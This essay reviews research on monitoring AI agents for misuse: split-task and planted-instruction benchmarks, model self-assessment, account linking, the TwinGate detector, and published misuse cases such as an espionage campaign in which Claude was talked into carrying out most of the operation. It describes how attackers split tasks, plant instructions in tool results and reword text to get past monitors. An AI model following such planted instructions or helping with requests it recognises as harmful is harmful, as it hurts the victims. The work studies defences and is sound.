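The draft at message 14 doesn't open the window because a draft harms nobody until somebody sends it. This rule suits agents that send things themselves better than it suits a chat service, where a fraudster who asks for a text from an invented grandson will send it from his own phone, so the harmful step never appears in the conversation.

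The scoring is also all or nothing. A flag at message 67 gets the same score as one at message 25, although by message 67 the attacker has the passwords and has been inside the portal. A flag on the user's request at message 24 scores nothing, even though it would stop the same emails as a flag at message 25.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark consists of about 6,200 synthetic conversations between a user, an agent and the agent's tools.

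| Type of conversation | Number | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks and ordinary tasks | 1,165 | 582 |
| Split tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | 582 |
| Split tasks that end when the agent refuses | 1,644 | 0 |
| Instructions planted in tool results | 2,828 | 1,881 |

The requests in the split tasks come from an earlier dataset. An open model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote the agent's replies and invented the results of every tool call. Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma the attacker's real goal so that it would play an agent that goes along with the plan. This might have left clues for monitors in the text, so they had Gemma rewrite 50 of the harmful conversations without giving it the goal. A monitor that had read the first eight messages separated the rewritten conversations from harmless ones about as well as it had the originals, with an AUC of 0.881 compared with 0.885.

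The timing labels are less reliable. Claude Opus 5 chose the message at which each window opens on the split tasks, without seeing the attacker's stated goal. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, and the timing results exclude those. A second model labeled 40 of the conversations and picked the same message in only 27. The two models' labels differed on whether particular actions were harmful, so a flag that counts as early under one model's labels may be on time under the other's.

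The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 are general models with different instructions and three use content classifiers. Each could flag at most 10 percent of the harmless conversations. That limit is generous given the base rates discussed earlier, but stricter limits were often unworkable. With Gemma as the monitor, the researchers tested three main designs against two kinds of attack. In five of the six combinations, no threshold kept false positives under 2 percent, because too many harmless conversations scored at or near the top of the scale. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about which designs work best than about whether any of them is ready to block real users.

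### Timing on split tasks

The table gives results for four designs on split tasks, all with Gemma as the monitor. The single-message monitor also judges the agent's action, but it doesn't see the rest of the conversation. The last column shows results at a threshold that the researchers fixed beforehand on a separate set of harmless conversations.

| Monitor | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the window | Same, threshold fixed beforehand |
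|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, judges the action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judges the goal | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Whole conversation, judges the action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Quotes from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

A monitor is clearly better at recognizing a split task when it sees the whole conversation. The goal-judging monitor is asked a different question from the single-message one and also sees more, but the action-judging monitor reaches nearly the same AUC, so the wider view must account for most of the gain. The goal-judging monitor beat the single-message one on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089. Mixing harmless requests into the conversation did little to hide an attack, reducing the flagged share of harmful conversations by one to five percentage points.

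A monitor of this kind doesn't need a large model. Qwen3.5 2B, which is small enough for a phone, reached an AUC of 0.941 on the split tasks without added requests. Lengthy reasoning wasn't worth the extra computation. When Pramod and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step, it wrote 49 to 80 times as much text and gained at most 0.036 in AUC. Qwen3.6 27B did slightly worse with the extra reasoning.

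The timing results are much worse. The goal-judging monitor flagged 96 percent of the harmful conversations, but its first flag fell in the window in only 17 percent, compared with 43 percent for the action-judging monitor. Almost all the other flags came too early.

Part of that difference is an artifact of the goal-judging monitor also scoring the user's messages. It often flags the request just before the agent's commitment, such as message 24 in the example. When the researchers allowed flags only on the agent's messages, the goal-judging monitor's score rose from 17 to 41 percent, almost matching the action-judging monitor's.

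The thresholds matter even more. The researchers got the 17 and 43 percent figures by choosing the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test conversations themselves, within the 10 percent limit. A provider has to choose thresholds before an attack happens. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the figures fell to 4 and 21 percent, below the single-message monitor's 33 percent. The researchers set these thresholds using only 58 harmless conversations, so luck plays a role, but averaging over 500 random selections of those conversations didn't change the ranking. The action-judging monitor rose to 26 percent, and the single-message monitor stayed at 33 percent.

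So showing a monitor more of the conversation improves detection but does not reliably improve timing. This is probably because a monitor with access to all the preparation starts flagging the conversation during the preparation, while a single-message monitor can flag only a message that looks bad in itself.

### Instructions planted in tool results

An agent reads emails, web pages and files, any of which may contain an instruction from an outsider. In a prompt injection attack, the agent obeys that instruction as though its user had given it. The benchmark includes this attack because the text contains a malicious request that the user didn't write, so a monitor that scores the text might give a different result from one that scores the user's intent.

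With Gemma, the AUC of the goal-judging monitor fell to 0.521 here, barely better than guessing. The action-judging monitor reached 0.985, and its first flag fell within the window in 95 percent of cases. That timing is less impressive than it looks because these windows usually contain only two messages, the agent's decision and the tool call that follows.

The monitor failed because it checks whether a conversation contains malicious requests, and all 2,828 conversations contain the planted instruction. That includes the 947 harmless ones, in which the agent ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. The monitor gave 63 percent of these harmless conversations the highest possible score.

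Existing content classifiers had a milder version of the problem. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.913 on split tasks and 0.803 on planted instructions, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.897 and 0.634. Their lists of forbidden content have no category for an agent that follows instructions planted by a third party.

The victim of a prompt injection is often the user, so a provider that read these flags as evidence of the user's intent would often investigate the wrong person. Judging the agent's actions only partly avoids this mistake, because it can show that the agent is sending private files to an unknown address, but the provider still has to trace who asked for that before it acts against an account.

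Pramod and colleagues also tested whether rewording could hide an attack. Gemma rewrote the agent's running commentary, and also the instruction itself in the planted-instruction cases, with up to five attempts per conversation. With the threshold set for 10 percent false positives, the rewording got past the action-judging monitor in one of 40 split tasks and in none of 40 planted instructions. Surface form evidently matters little to this monitor. But the test kept the agent's actions fixed, and a real attacker could choose different ones. The researchers cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a separate test in which a misbehaving agent designs its own actions. There, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.6 at a 1 percent false-positive rate missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten tries.

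### When the model refuses

If the agent declines to help, a monitor that judges actions should have nothing to flag. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful conversations up to a chosen point and had the agent refuse there. Since the text before the refusal is unchanged, any difference in the monitor's verdict must come from the refusal or from what the agent would have done next.

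The action-judging monitors mostly did not flag the refusals themselves, but many had already flagged the conversation by then. The flag rate of 28 to 48 percent mentioned earlier comes from conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step, so these monitors were flagging preparation such as research and drafts. That rate is about three to five times the 10 percent that the researchers allowed on ordinary traffic.

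The goal-judging monitor with Gemma flagged 95 percent, and it usually treated the refusal as further evidence. Nine of the ten models that ran this monitor gave refusals average scores between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. There is some logic to this, because an agent that declines because the requests look like fraud has stated a suspicion about the user's goal, which is what the monitor must estimate. A harmful goal is still harmful after a refusal, and the user can try again elsewhere or in a new conversation.

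However, flagging such a conversation prevents nothing. It takes up reviewers' time, and a provider that acts on the flag is responding to what the user seemed to want.

### Whether an early flag is a success

The benchmark counts a monitor as failing if it stops the phishing scheme at message 14, even though this still prevents the email from reaching a company's employees.

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message or profiling a private person from public pages. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one was an error, which flagged an agent for reading the mailbox of the person it was working for. The researchers conclude that their timing score understates how much the monitors detect. That seems right, and it means most early flags were correct about where the conversation was going.

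The monitor had to decide before anyone knew where the conversation was going. Companies sometimes send their own employees fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. A security team preparing such a test might ask an agent to research the company, draft the email and open an account to send it from. By message 24, the attacker in the example has asked only for these same things. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag that team, because its harmless conversations are ordinary multi-step tasks. For people whose legitimate work looks alarming, the false-positive rate could be far above 10 percent.

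The same example makes actions hard to judge, because the security team would also send the emails. Message 25 doesn't show whether the user is an attacker either. Only the team has the company's permission, and the conversation may contain no evidence of that beyond the user's word. Deciding that an action is harmful therefore still involves a guess about the user. The guess becomes more reliable as the conversation continues. By message 51, when the agent logs in with an employee's password, fewer innocent explanations remain, though the user might still be a hired tester.

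Waiting for that certainty is risky because some steps can't be undone. In the example, the last good moment to intervene is just before the agent sends the emails, when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A sensible provider would have the agent pause there and ask who authorized the mailing. A real security team can answer easily. An attacker can lie, but the provider can check the answer while the emails stay unsent.

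Earlier flags can still be useful if they only lead to closer monitoring, which affects a harmless user little apart from the loss of privacy. If an early flag leads to a block or a mark against the account, the user is punished for intent alone, before they have harmed anyone. This is easiest to justify when the preparation is itself the dangerous part, as with instructions for a weapon.

### Self-assessment

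Rereading a long conversation after every message takes a lot of computing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a way to avoid this by having Claude judge each conversation itself. After every response, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and explains in one sentence what led to the assessment.

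Self-assessment takes little extra computation because a language model already has to process the whole conversation to write a reply, and it keeps the intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache. A separate monitor would have to process the conversation again. Self-assessment reuses the stored results, so the model only has to process a short instruction and generate a few words of output.

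The extra computing is less than 2 percent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1 percent for the two-stage filter described earlier, which covers far fewer kinds of harm.

In self-assessment, Claude judges the whole conversation after each response and scores the request more than the action. It separately records whether it refused, so the provider can decide how much weight to give a refused request. Without that record, self-assessment might mishandle refusals as the goal-judging monitors did. The assessment doesn't appear in the chat, and Claude doesn't read it when writing its next reply.

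凤凰网 describes two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote sample assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from the assessments, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful requests in the examples. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, flagging and classifying harm correctly, noting refusals, and setting priorities close to the stronger model's.

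The skill of detecting misuse seems to carry over to kinds that weren't in the training data. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or of fraud, detection in the missing category hardly fell. Detection also depends heavily on the model's ability. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest caught 96 percent.

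### What the 78 percent measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues make clear that these figures compare self-assessment with the stronger classifier, but 凤凰网 misreports them as the share of violations caught.

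The stronger classifier, which is the standard for comparison, is a model with instructions, and Anthropic makes its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning Claude. The 78 percent therefore measures agreement between two related systems, and misuse that both miss doesn't lower it. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 percent of real misuse and never flags anything wrongly. Self-assessment would catch 78 percent of that, or about 62 percent of all misuse. It might also catch none, some or all of the 20 percent that the classifier misses, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 62 to 82 percent.

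The false-positive rate is uncertain for the same reason. A harmful conversation that self-assessment flags but the stronger classifier passes counts as a false positive. Some of these may be self-assessment's most valuable finds, because Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

凤凰网 reports two such cases. In one, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In the other, self-assessment led in September to the discovery of a group using Anthropic's coding agent to automate scams in which a fraudster wins a victim's trust over time before taking their money.

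These cases are better evidence of usefulness than the 78 percent figure, because they don't depend on another classifier's verdict. They are less informative about accuracy on single conversations, because a monitor that caught only 16 percent of a customer's 100,000 violations would still raise 16,000 flags, enough to draw attention to that customer. The case does suggest that the other safeguards weren't set up to detect this material or couldn't recognize it, and that a general judgment about harm can fill such gaps.

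Most flags will still be false because misuse is rare, so Anthropic doesn't act on them one at a time. A program groups them by organization each night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. A nightly check is quick enough to end a fraud campaign that runs for weeks, but it would come too late to stop a phishing scheme that an agent completes in an afternoon.

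### A judge inside the conversation

Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a live filter. It lowered the success rate of attacks only from 79 to 54 percent, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. According to 凤凰网, this is because a blocked attacker knows at once which message caused the block and can try another version, whereas silent flagging gives the attacker no feedback.

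O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation is the same one that a clever prompt may just have deceived. The deceptive text is still in its context when it writes the assessment. A small separate classifier understands less, but the user hasn't spent the conversation persuading it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both the model's own assessment, for subtle cases, and fixed rules outside the model, for limits that the model's reasoning can't override.

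The objection is weaker than it seems, because models often help with requests they can tell are harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30 percent of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Those models are old, but the finding explains how a model might give a bad answer and then report it accurately. The same tests found that asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialized filters on sale at the time.

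Some attacks work by convincing the model that a request is innocent, and those are likely to corrupt its self-assessment as well as its answer. They may account for some of the 22 percent of conversations that the stronger classifier flagged and self-assessment didn't. Anthropic could test this by having a fresh copy of the same model read those conversations without taking part in them. If the copy recognized the harm, the attack had probably convinced the original model that the request was innocent.

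## Linking conversations and accounts

A conversation-level monitor starts each new chat without the evidence from earlier ones, even when someone has spread a single task over several chats. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who used free accounts to build spying and phishing tools this way. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective once the actor broke the projects into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

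Connecting those sessions requires a stateful monitor, which records earlier activity and uses it in later judgments. The provider then has to decide whose activity to link.

### What a provider can link

| Link | What it connects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Conversations under one login | One person may have many accounts, or many people may share one |
| Payment details | Accounts that the same card pays for | An employer may pay for a whole office, and free accounts have no card |
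| Infrastructure | Accounts that use the same servers or network addresses | Strangers may use the same university network |
| Habits | Accounts that send requests in the same unusual format | Many people may copy a popular template |

Accounts often don't correspond to individual people, although they are the obvious unit for grouping conversations. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh using 29 accounts. It also found a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account, and those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated those messages as one person's history would mix the goals of unrelated customers into a single estimate.

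An account used for an attack can also belong to a victim. One hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties and related organizations using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The attacks therefore appeared among the normal traffic of the keys' owners. A provider that estimated the owners' intent from that traffic would accuse the wrong people.

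Shared infrastructure can link accounts that someone wanted to keep separate. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies (servers that relay other people's traffic) that a group of banned accounts had also used. Two Chinese surveillance operations shared an exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides where its users are. This is much weaker evidence of a link, because the VPN's other customers use the same exit point.

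Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can switch accounts, but point out that switching takes effort, may require new means of payment, and can create unusual patterns of its own. Banks already have to verify their customers, so a provider might one day use payment records to identify who is behind an account. These obstacles could deter a small-time fraudster, but a state intelligence service would probably get around them.

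### Choosing which messages to keep

Even if a provider links all conversations and accounts correctly, a busy user's history is too long for a monitor to reread at every request. Brown and colleagues tested two ways to shorten it.

The first defense keeps the latest messages, with an assumed limit of about 30, since a monitor that accepts 32,000 tokens could read roughly 32 messages of 1,000 tokens each. The second defense scores each message for suspicion when it arrives and keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old they are. When a new message comes in, a model reads those 30, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

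A rough calculation shows why selecting messages by suspicion works better than selecting them by recency. Suppose a user has sent 400 messages, with the six parts of a harmful task scattered among them at random. Usually, none of the six would be among the latest 30. If the suspicion scores follow bell curves and have an AUC of 0.76, which the trained Llama Guard classifier reached on single parts, about two of the six would be among the 30 most suspicious messages. That may or may not be enough for the monitor to recognize the task.

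Keeping the most suspicious messages raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama Guard 3 8B, a small classifier, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. The lower figures appear to come from judging messages one at a time. If so, the gains measure the value of having a history, rather than the advantage of keeping the most suspicious messages over keeping the latest ones. The larger model probably gained more because it was better at finding connections among 30 messages. Large amounts of harmless traffic still weaken both defenses, especially the one that keeps the latest messages.

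An AUC of 0.86 could justify a closer look at an account, but it is too low to justify cutting people off automatically. When Brown and colleagues set the second defense to catch 90 percent of harmful cases, only 13 to 19 percent of its flags were right. They call the other 81 to 87 percent a false-positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong. The harmless users in this test asked about hazardous subjects, so ordinary users should be easier to clear, but harmful users are much rarer in real traffic.

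### Grouping requests without user identities

Judging a query by comparing it with earlier ones is an older idea than chatbots. An attacker who can't inspect how an image classifier works may send it many slightly altered copies of one picture to find a change that produces the wrong answer. As Brown and colleagues recount, researchers built detectors that compared each new image with a window of earlier queries. Later versions sped up the search by comparing compact fingerprints, but attacks that adapted to such detectors still beat them.

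Those detectors could rely on surface form because near-copies of a picture look alike. The parts of a split task don't look alike, so a detector has to connect them some other way.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, attempt this without using information about users, such as accounts, payment details or network addresses. They assume that the provider receives a single stream of anonymous requests, with the parts of an attack scattered among other users' messages.

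TwinGate converts each request into two vectors, which are lists of numbers that software can compare. A standard language model produces the first vector, which represents the literal meaning of the text. A second model produces a vector meant to represent the harmful task that the request might belong to. The researchers trained this second model on harmful tasks that three other models had split into parts. They gave the original request and all its parts the same label. For each harmful request i, the training reduces this quantity:

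loss(i) = −average over p of log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) ]

Here z is a request's vector, p stands for each other request with the same label, and j stands for every other request in the training batch. The constant τ controls how much the closest neighbors count. The product zᵢ · zₚ grows as two vectors get closer, so the loss falls when parts of the same task move together and when unrelated requests move away. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes them away from the harmful groups but never pulls them toward one another. A version trained to group harmless requests too performed far worse.

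The original request is important in training because two parts may have nothing in common except the task they serve. Each part is somewhat related to the whole task, so pulling every part toward the original also brings the parts closer to one another. Leaving the original out of training made the results much worse. The tests excluded it because an attacker who splits a task has no reason to send the whole.

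When a request arrives, TwinGate makes up to two comparisons:

1. If the literal vector nearly matches that of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, it compares the second vector with those of all earlier requests. It blocks the new request if at least one of them is close enough, and allows it if none is.

The first part of an attack normally gets through because nothing similar has arrived yet. The researchers also tried waiting for two or three similar requests before blocking, while keeping the false-positive rate below 0.2 percent.

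| Similar earlier requests required | Share of attacks caught | Average position of the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Requiring only one match is best here. An attacker then gets between one and two answers on average before the first block. In the main test, TwinGate caught over 76 percent of attacks with the same limit on false positives. Llama Guard 3 and Intent-FT, which judge one message at a time, caught far fewer at a comparable false-positive rate. A monitor that kept a fixed window of recent requests came closer, but it wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of harmless requests.

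TwinGate is also fast because its two models are small and don't generate text. It handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four GPUs.

An attack counts as caught if TwinGate blocks any one of its parts, but a block doesn't prove that the attacker failed, so Sun, Li and colleagues also ran an automated attacker that could retry after a block. It succeeded about 99 percent of the time against an undefended model and about 9 percent against one with TwinGate. Attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded at most 18 percent of the time, even with a full copy of TwinGate's trained model. Retrying helped little because each failed attempt stayed in the record and made the next one easier to recognize.

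The researchers also derive a limit on how many parts an attacker could get past TwinGate:

n ≤ (2R / r)ᵈ

Requests useful for the task lie in a region of radius R with d dimensions, and two requests avoid a block only if they are at least r apart. This limits how many unblocked requests fit in the region. But if R is 1.5 times r and d is 10, the limit is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and an attacker may need only a handful. The simulated attacks are much better evidence than this bound.

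### How far the TwinGate results carry over

The tests used 3.62 million requests that the researchers assembled from public datasets or generated from them. The same three models split both the harmless and the harmful tasks into requests, so TwinGate couldn't distinguish them by writing style. But the researchers discarded any supposedly harmless request that a Llama Guard model flagged. This probably removed many questions from people like toxicologists and security professionals, whom a filter is especially likely to block by mistake. The false-positive rate on real traffic could therefore be well above 0.2 percent.

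Even a 0.2 percent rate of wrongful blocks matters, because it applies to each request. If the errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless requests in a month would have an 18 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. In a million requests containing 100 split tasks, TwinGate would catch about 76 of the tasks and block nearly 2,000 harmless requests.

TwinGate also doesn't determine whether two requests came from the same person. It blocks a request that resembles an earlier one in the way that parts of a harmful task resemble each other, even if someone else sent the earlier one. Two nursing students asking related questions about overdoses might trigger a block that neither would have triggered alone. Like any filter that uses only text, it can't distinguish between the identical requests described earlier, which were harmful in one trial and harmless in the next.

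Someone could also fill a shared record with requests designed to get harmless users blocked. When the researchers simulated this with an attacker who knew what those users would ask, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2 percent.

Memory is a more practical limit. One GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about 6 million requests, which would arrive in an hour at TwinGate's top speed. An attacker who waited longer between parts could send the next one after the record had dropped the earlier ones. Merging similar old entries helps, and performance held up well when the record had room for a quarter of all the requests received, but it dropped noticeably at 15 percent. The record must therefore still grow with the period the provider wants to cover, and a larger record retains more information about users.

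### What exposed misuse in practice

Documented cases show how providers have found misuse outside experiments. They are a skewed sample, because providers choose which cases to publish and undetected cases are missing, so they can show that a signal has worked but not how often it works. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified. For comparison, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

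| Case | What single messages looked like | What exposed the activity | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Plausible security work | Account activity | The group had targeted about 30 organizations |
| Guided rocket in Yemen | Software engineering with its purpose hidden | An investigation into weapons work | The group had test-fired a rocket |
| Virus research platform | A grant application describing risky research | A content classifier | Research was under way |
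| Fake news in Bangladesh | Requests for invented news | An internal investigation | The actor had at least 1,500 headlines |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Mostly ordinary journalism | An outside tip | The station was broadcasting the material daily |
| Fraudulent job applications | Help with cover letters and interviews | A pattern across users' histories | The applicants had applied |
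| Las Vegas explosion | Questions about legal products | A police investigation | The bomb had gone off |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example of a harmful operation built from plausible requests. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group convinced Claude that the group was a cybersecurity company doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

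Brown and colleagues cite the campaign as evidence that monitoring accounts can work, because Anthropic stopped it partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. However, Anthropic didn't specify how the group divided its work among identities. The case supports looking beyond single messages, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had to link separate accounts or could have detected the campaign from the history of one.

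In the rocket case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, concealed what the software was for, and divided the work so that no session revealed the whole project. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic has concluded that this kind of orchestration now distinguishes high-risk actors better than technical skill does. Orchestration is hard to recognize in one message because it is a pattern across many sessions.

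Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. An internal investigation into suspected weapons development eventually found the group, so it was identified by the purpose of its work. By then, the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude for help finding out why. It had also built simulation software that runs without Claude, which it could keep using after a ban.

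In the virus case, by contrast, one message was enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. The applicants were civilian researchers but listed a military institute as the site of the work, so Anthropic looked further.

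It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Much of the content was unavailable because the platform used a service with zero data retention, a promise not to keep customers' prompts and responses. But its developers also used accounts outside that service, where they discussed their customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

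The investigation exposed a network but didn't establish what the scientists wanted. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and similar research could help produce a vaccine. Linking conversations and accounts provided useful evidence by showing who was working together and how they concealed it, but they may have concealed it simply because they weren't allowed to use Claude at all.

In a case from Bangladesh, the wording of the requests should have been a strong clue. One person used 29 accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to ask Claude for invented political news in Bengali. Each batch consisted of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. The total was at least 1,500 headlines, which is about 100 batches, or three to four per account. A monitor that counted suspicious requests in each account separately might find too few to act on.

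The fixed batches also helped Anthropic. After the bans, it built detection methods around the operation's habits, in case the same person returned under other names. Surface form is useful here because the same unusual format in many accounts suggests that one person is behind them, even though investigators can infer almost nothing about someone's intent from a request for exactly 15 headlines.

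Some operations came to light only because someone outside Anthropic noticed them. The company's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources as sources of leads, alongside its own detection tools. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write scripts for a local radio station. Most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, although the user told Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French messages. Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. By then, the station was broadcasting the material every day and local news outlets were carrying it.

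Another tip, from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its own platform, led Anthropic to someone producing batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous political opinion in Kenya. This tip was much more timely, because the posts hadn't reached any real audience. Providers may need to share such information because when a person moves to another company's model, the new provider has no earlier messages to link.

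The job-application fraud, which OpenAI reported in February 2025, is harder to detect from text. The applicants used a model at each stage of recruitment to get remote jobs under false identities. Helping a real applicant write a cover letter is harmless, and a good letter for an invented applicant looks the same. Brown and colleagues argue that OpenAI needed to compare many users' histories to recognize the scheme. For example, one person preparing for interviews under several names is suspicious, although a careers adviser's account could look similar.

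The Las Vegas case is the least encouraging for this approach. In January 2025, a soldier set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a hotel. One person died and seven were injured. He had asked ChatGPT about ammunition, products for target shooting and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Police disclosed these questions after the explosion.

Brown and colleagues treat his questions as a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts. But he may not have been trying to hide anything, and may just have been looking up what he wanted to know. Either way, even if a monitor had processed all the questions together, the more likely explanation would still have been that he enjoyed shooting and fireworks. Many other ChatGPT users must have had similar histories, and a provider that reported him on this evidence would have had to report them too.

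## What intent inference costs users

Searching users' histories for people like the Las Vegas bomber also affects everyone else whose history the provider searches.

### Five costs

Inferring intent can cost users in five ways, and a surface filter imposes some of these costs too.

| Cost | Surface filter | Intent inference |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps messages longer | No, it can check a message and discard it | Usually, because evidence of a goal accumulates |
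| Strangers may read the messages | Only if the provider sends matches to reviewers | Likely, because software can't settle the uncertain cases |
| A guess about the user's goal goes on record | No, only the fact that a text matched | Yes |
| Innocent people come under suspicion | Yes, when words mislead | Yes, including people whose words are unremarkable |
| People ask less | Yes, they avoid certain words | Yes, they may avoid whole subjects |

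A surface filter intrudes little on users' privacy as long as a match has few consequences. If a match sends the conversation to a reviewer who must decide what the user meant, the provider has begun to infer intent, and the user may bear all five costs.

One risk of keeping messages longer is that police, litigants and hackers can obtain more of them. Authorities requested the content of OpenAI users' data 75 times in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those cases. In the first half of 2026, content requests rose to 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, and some of the growth may just reflect more users.

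### When a use breaks expectations

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) helps explain what users may lose when a provider analyzes messages they have already given it. In her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the social setting where it was shared, not that it stays secret. Every social setting has such norms, and people share things expecting others to follow them.

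Nissenbaum's theory describes a flow of information by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. A flow breaks the expectations under which somebody shared the information when one of these features changes and the norms of the setting don't allow the change. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects the doctor to share this with a specialist, but not with her employer.

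Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine is dangerous. If a filter checks the question and discards it, no one new receives the information. If a reviewer reads it, a stranger now has it. If the provider records that the user may be suicidal, it holds a claim about the user's state of mind, which is a different kind of information from a question about a medicine. If the provider reports the user to the police, the information goes to another new recipient and on different terms.

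A new flow may still be justified despite the breach. Nissenbaum would next ask whether it serves important values, including the purposes of the setting, better than the old one did. For example, many places require doctors to report gunshot wounds, and patients still go to hospital.

The theory is hard to apply to chatbots because people haven't agreed on what kind of setting a chatbot is. Some use it as a search engine, and others as a doctor, a colleague or a diary. Selling an advertiser the inference that a user is ill would break the norms of nearly all of these. Telling the police about a murder plan would break the norms of a diary, but not necessarily those of a doctor's office. A privacy policy can't remove this uncertainty if few users have read it.

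### The inferred goal as a sensitive fact

An inferred goal can be more sensitive than anything the user wrote. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that looks up normal blood pressure and then requests low-sodium recipes. Neither request names an illness, but together they suggest the user has high blood pressure.

Yao and colleagues' experiment concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools such as maps or booking services. The company that runs a tool sees only the tool's description, the details the agent sends and the result that goes back, not the user's question. The researchers assume that this company does its job honestly but also analyzes its logs.

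IntentMiner uses a language model to examine the tool calls one at a time. For each call, the model guesses the user's purpose from the tool's name and description, adds details such as places and names from the agent's request, and uses the result to check and correct the guess. Finally, it combines the guesses into one statement of what the user wanted.

The researchers used ToolACE, a synthetic collection in which 1,043 conversations involve tool calls. Three other models judged whether each inferred intent matched the user's original question. Four of the six models that ran IntentMiner inferred a matching intent in 83 to 86 percent of cases, while Claude 3.5 and Qwen3 did so in 77 and 73 percent. Only the best of the six reached the "over 85%" reported in the paper's abstract.

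Some of this success required little inference. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent sends the user's blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar categories to a food-recommendation tool, so the tool's operator hardly needs to deduce a health problem. "Intent" here also means what the user asked for, which is usually easier to recover than why they asked. The result still matters for misuse monitoring, because a log of the agent's actions is evidence of what someone wanted even if the conversation is deleted.

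Wrong inferences harm users' privacy too. Even the best model was wrong about once in seven attempts. Someone whose record contains a false guess about an illness or a crime usually can't correct it, because they don't know it exists.

### Unequal errors

False suspicion affects some users more than others. Models and filters already refuse many legitimate requests from people in security, medicine and biology. A monitor that tracks people over time could make this imbalance worse, because a penetration tester or a toxicologist sends alarming requests every working day.

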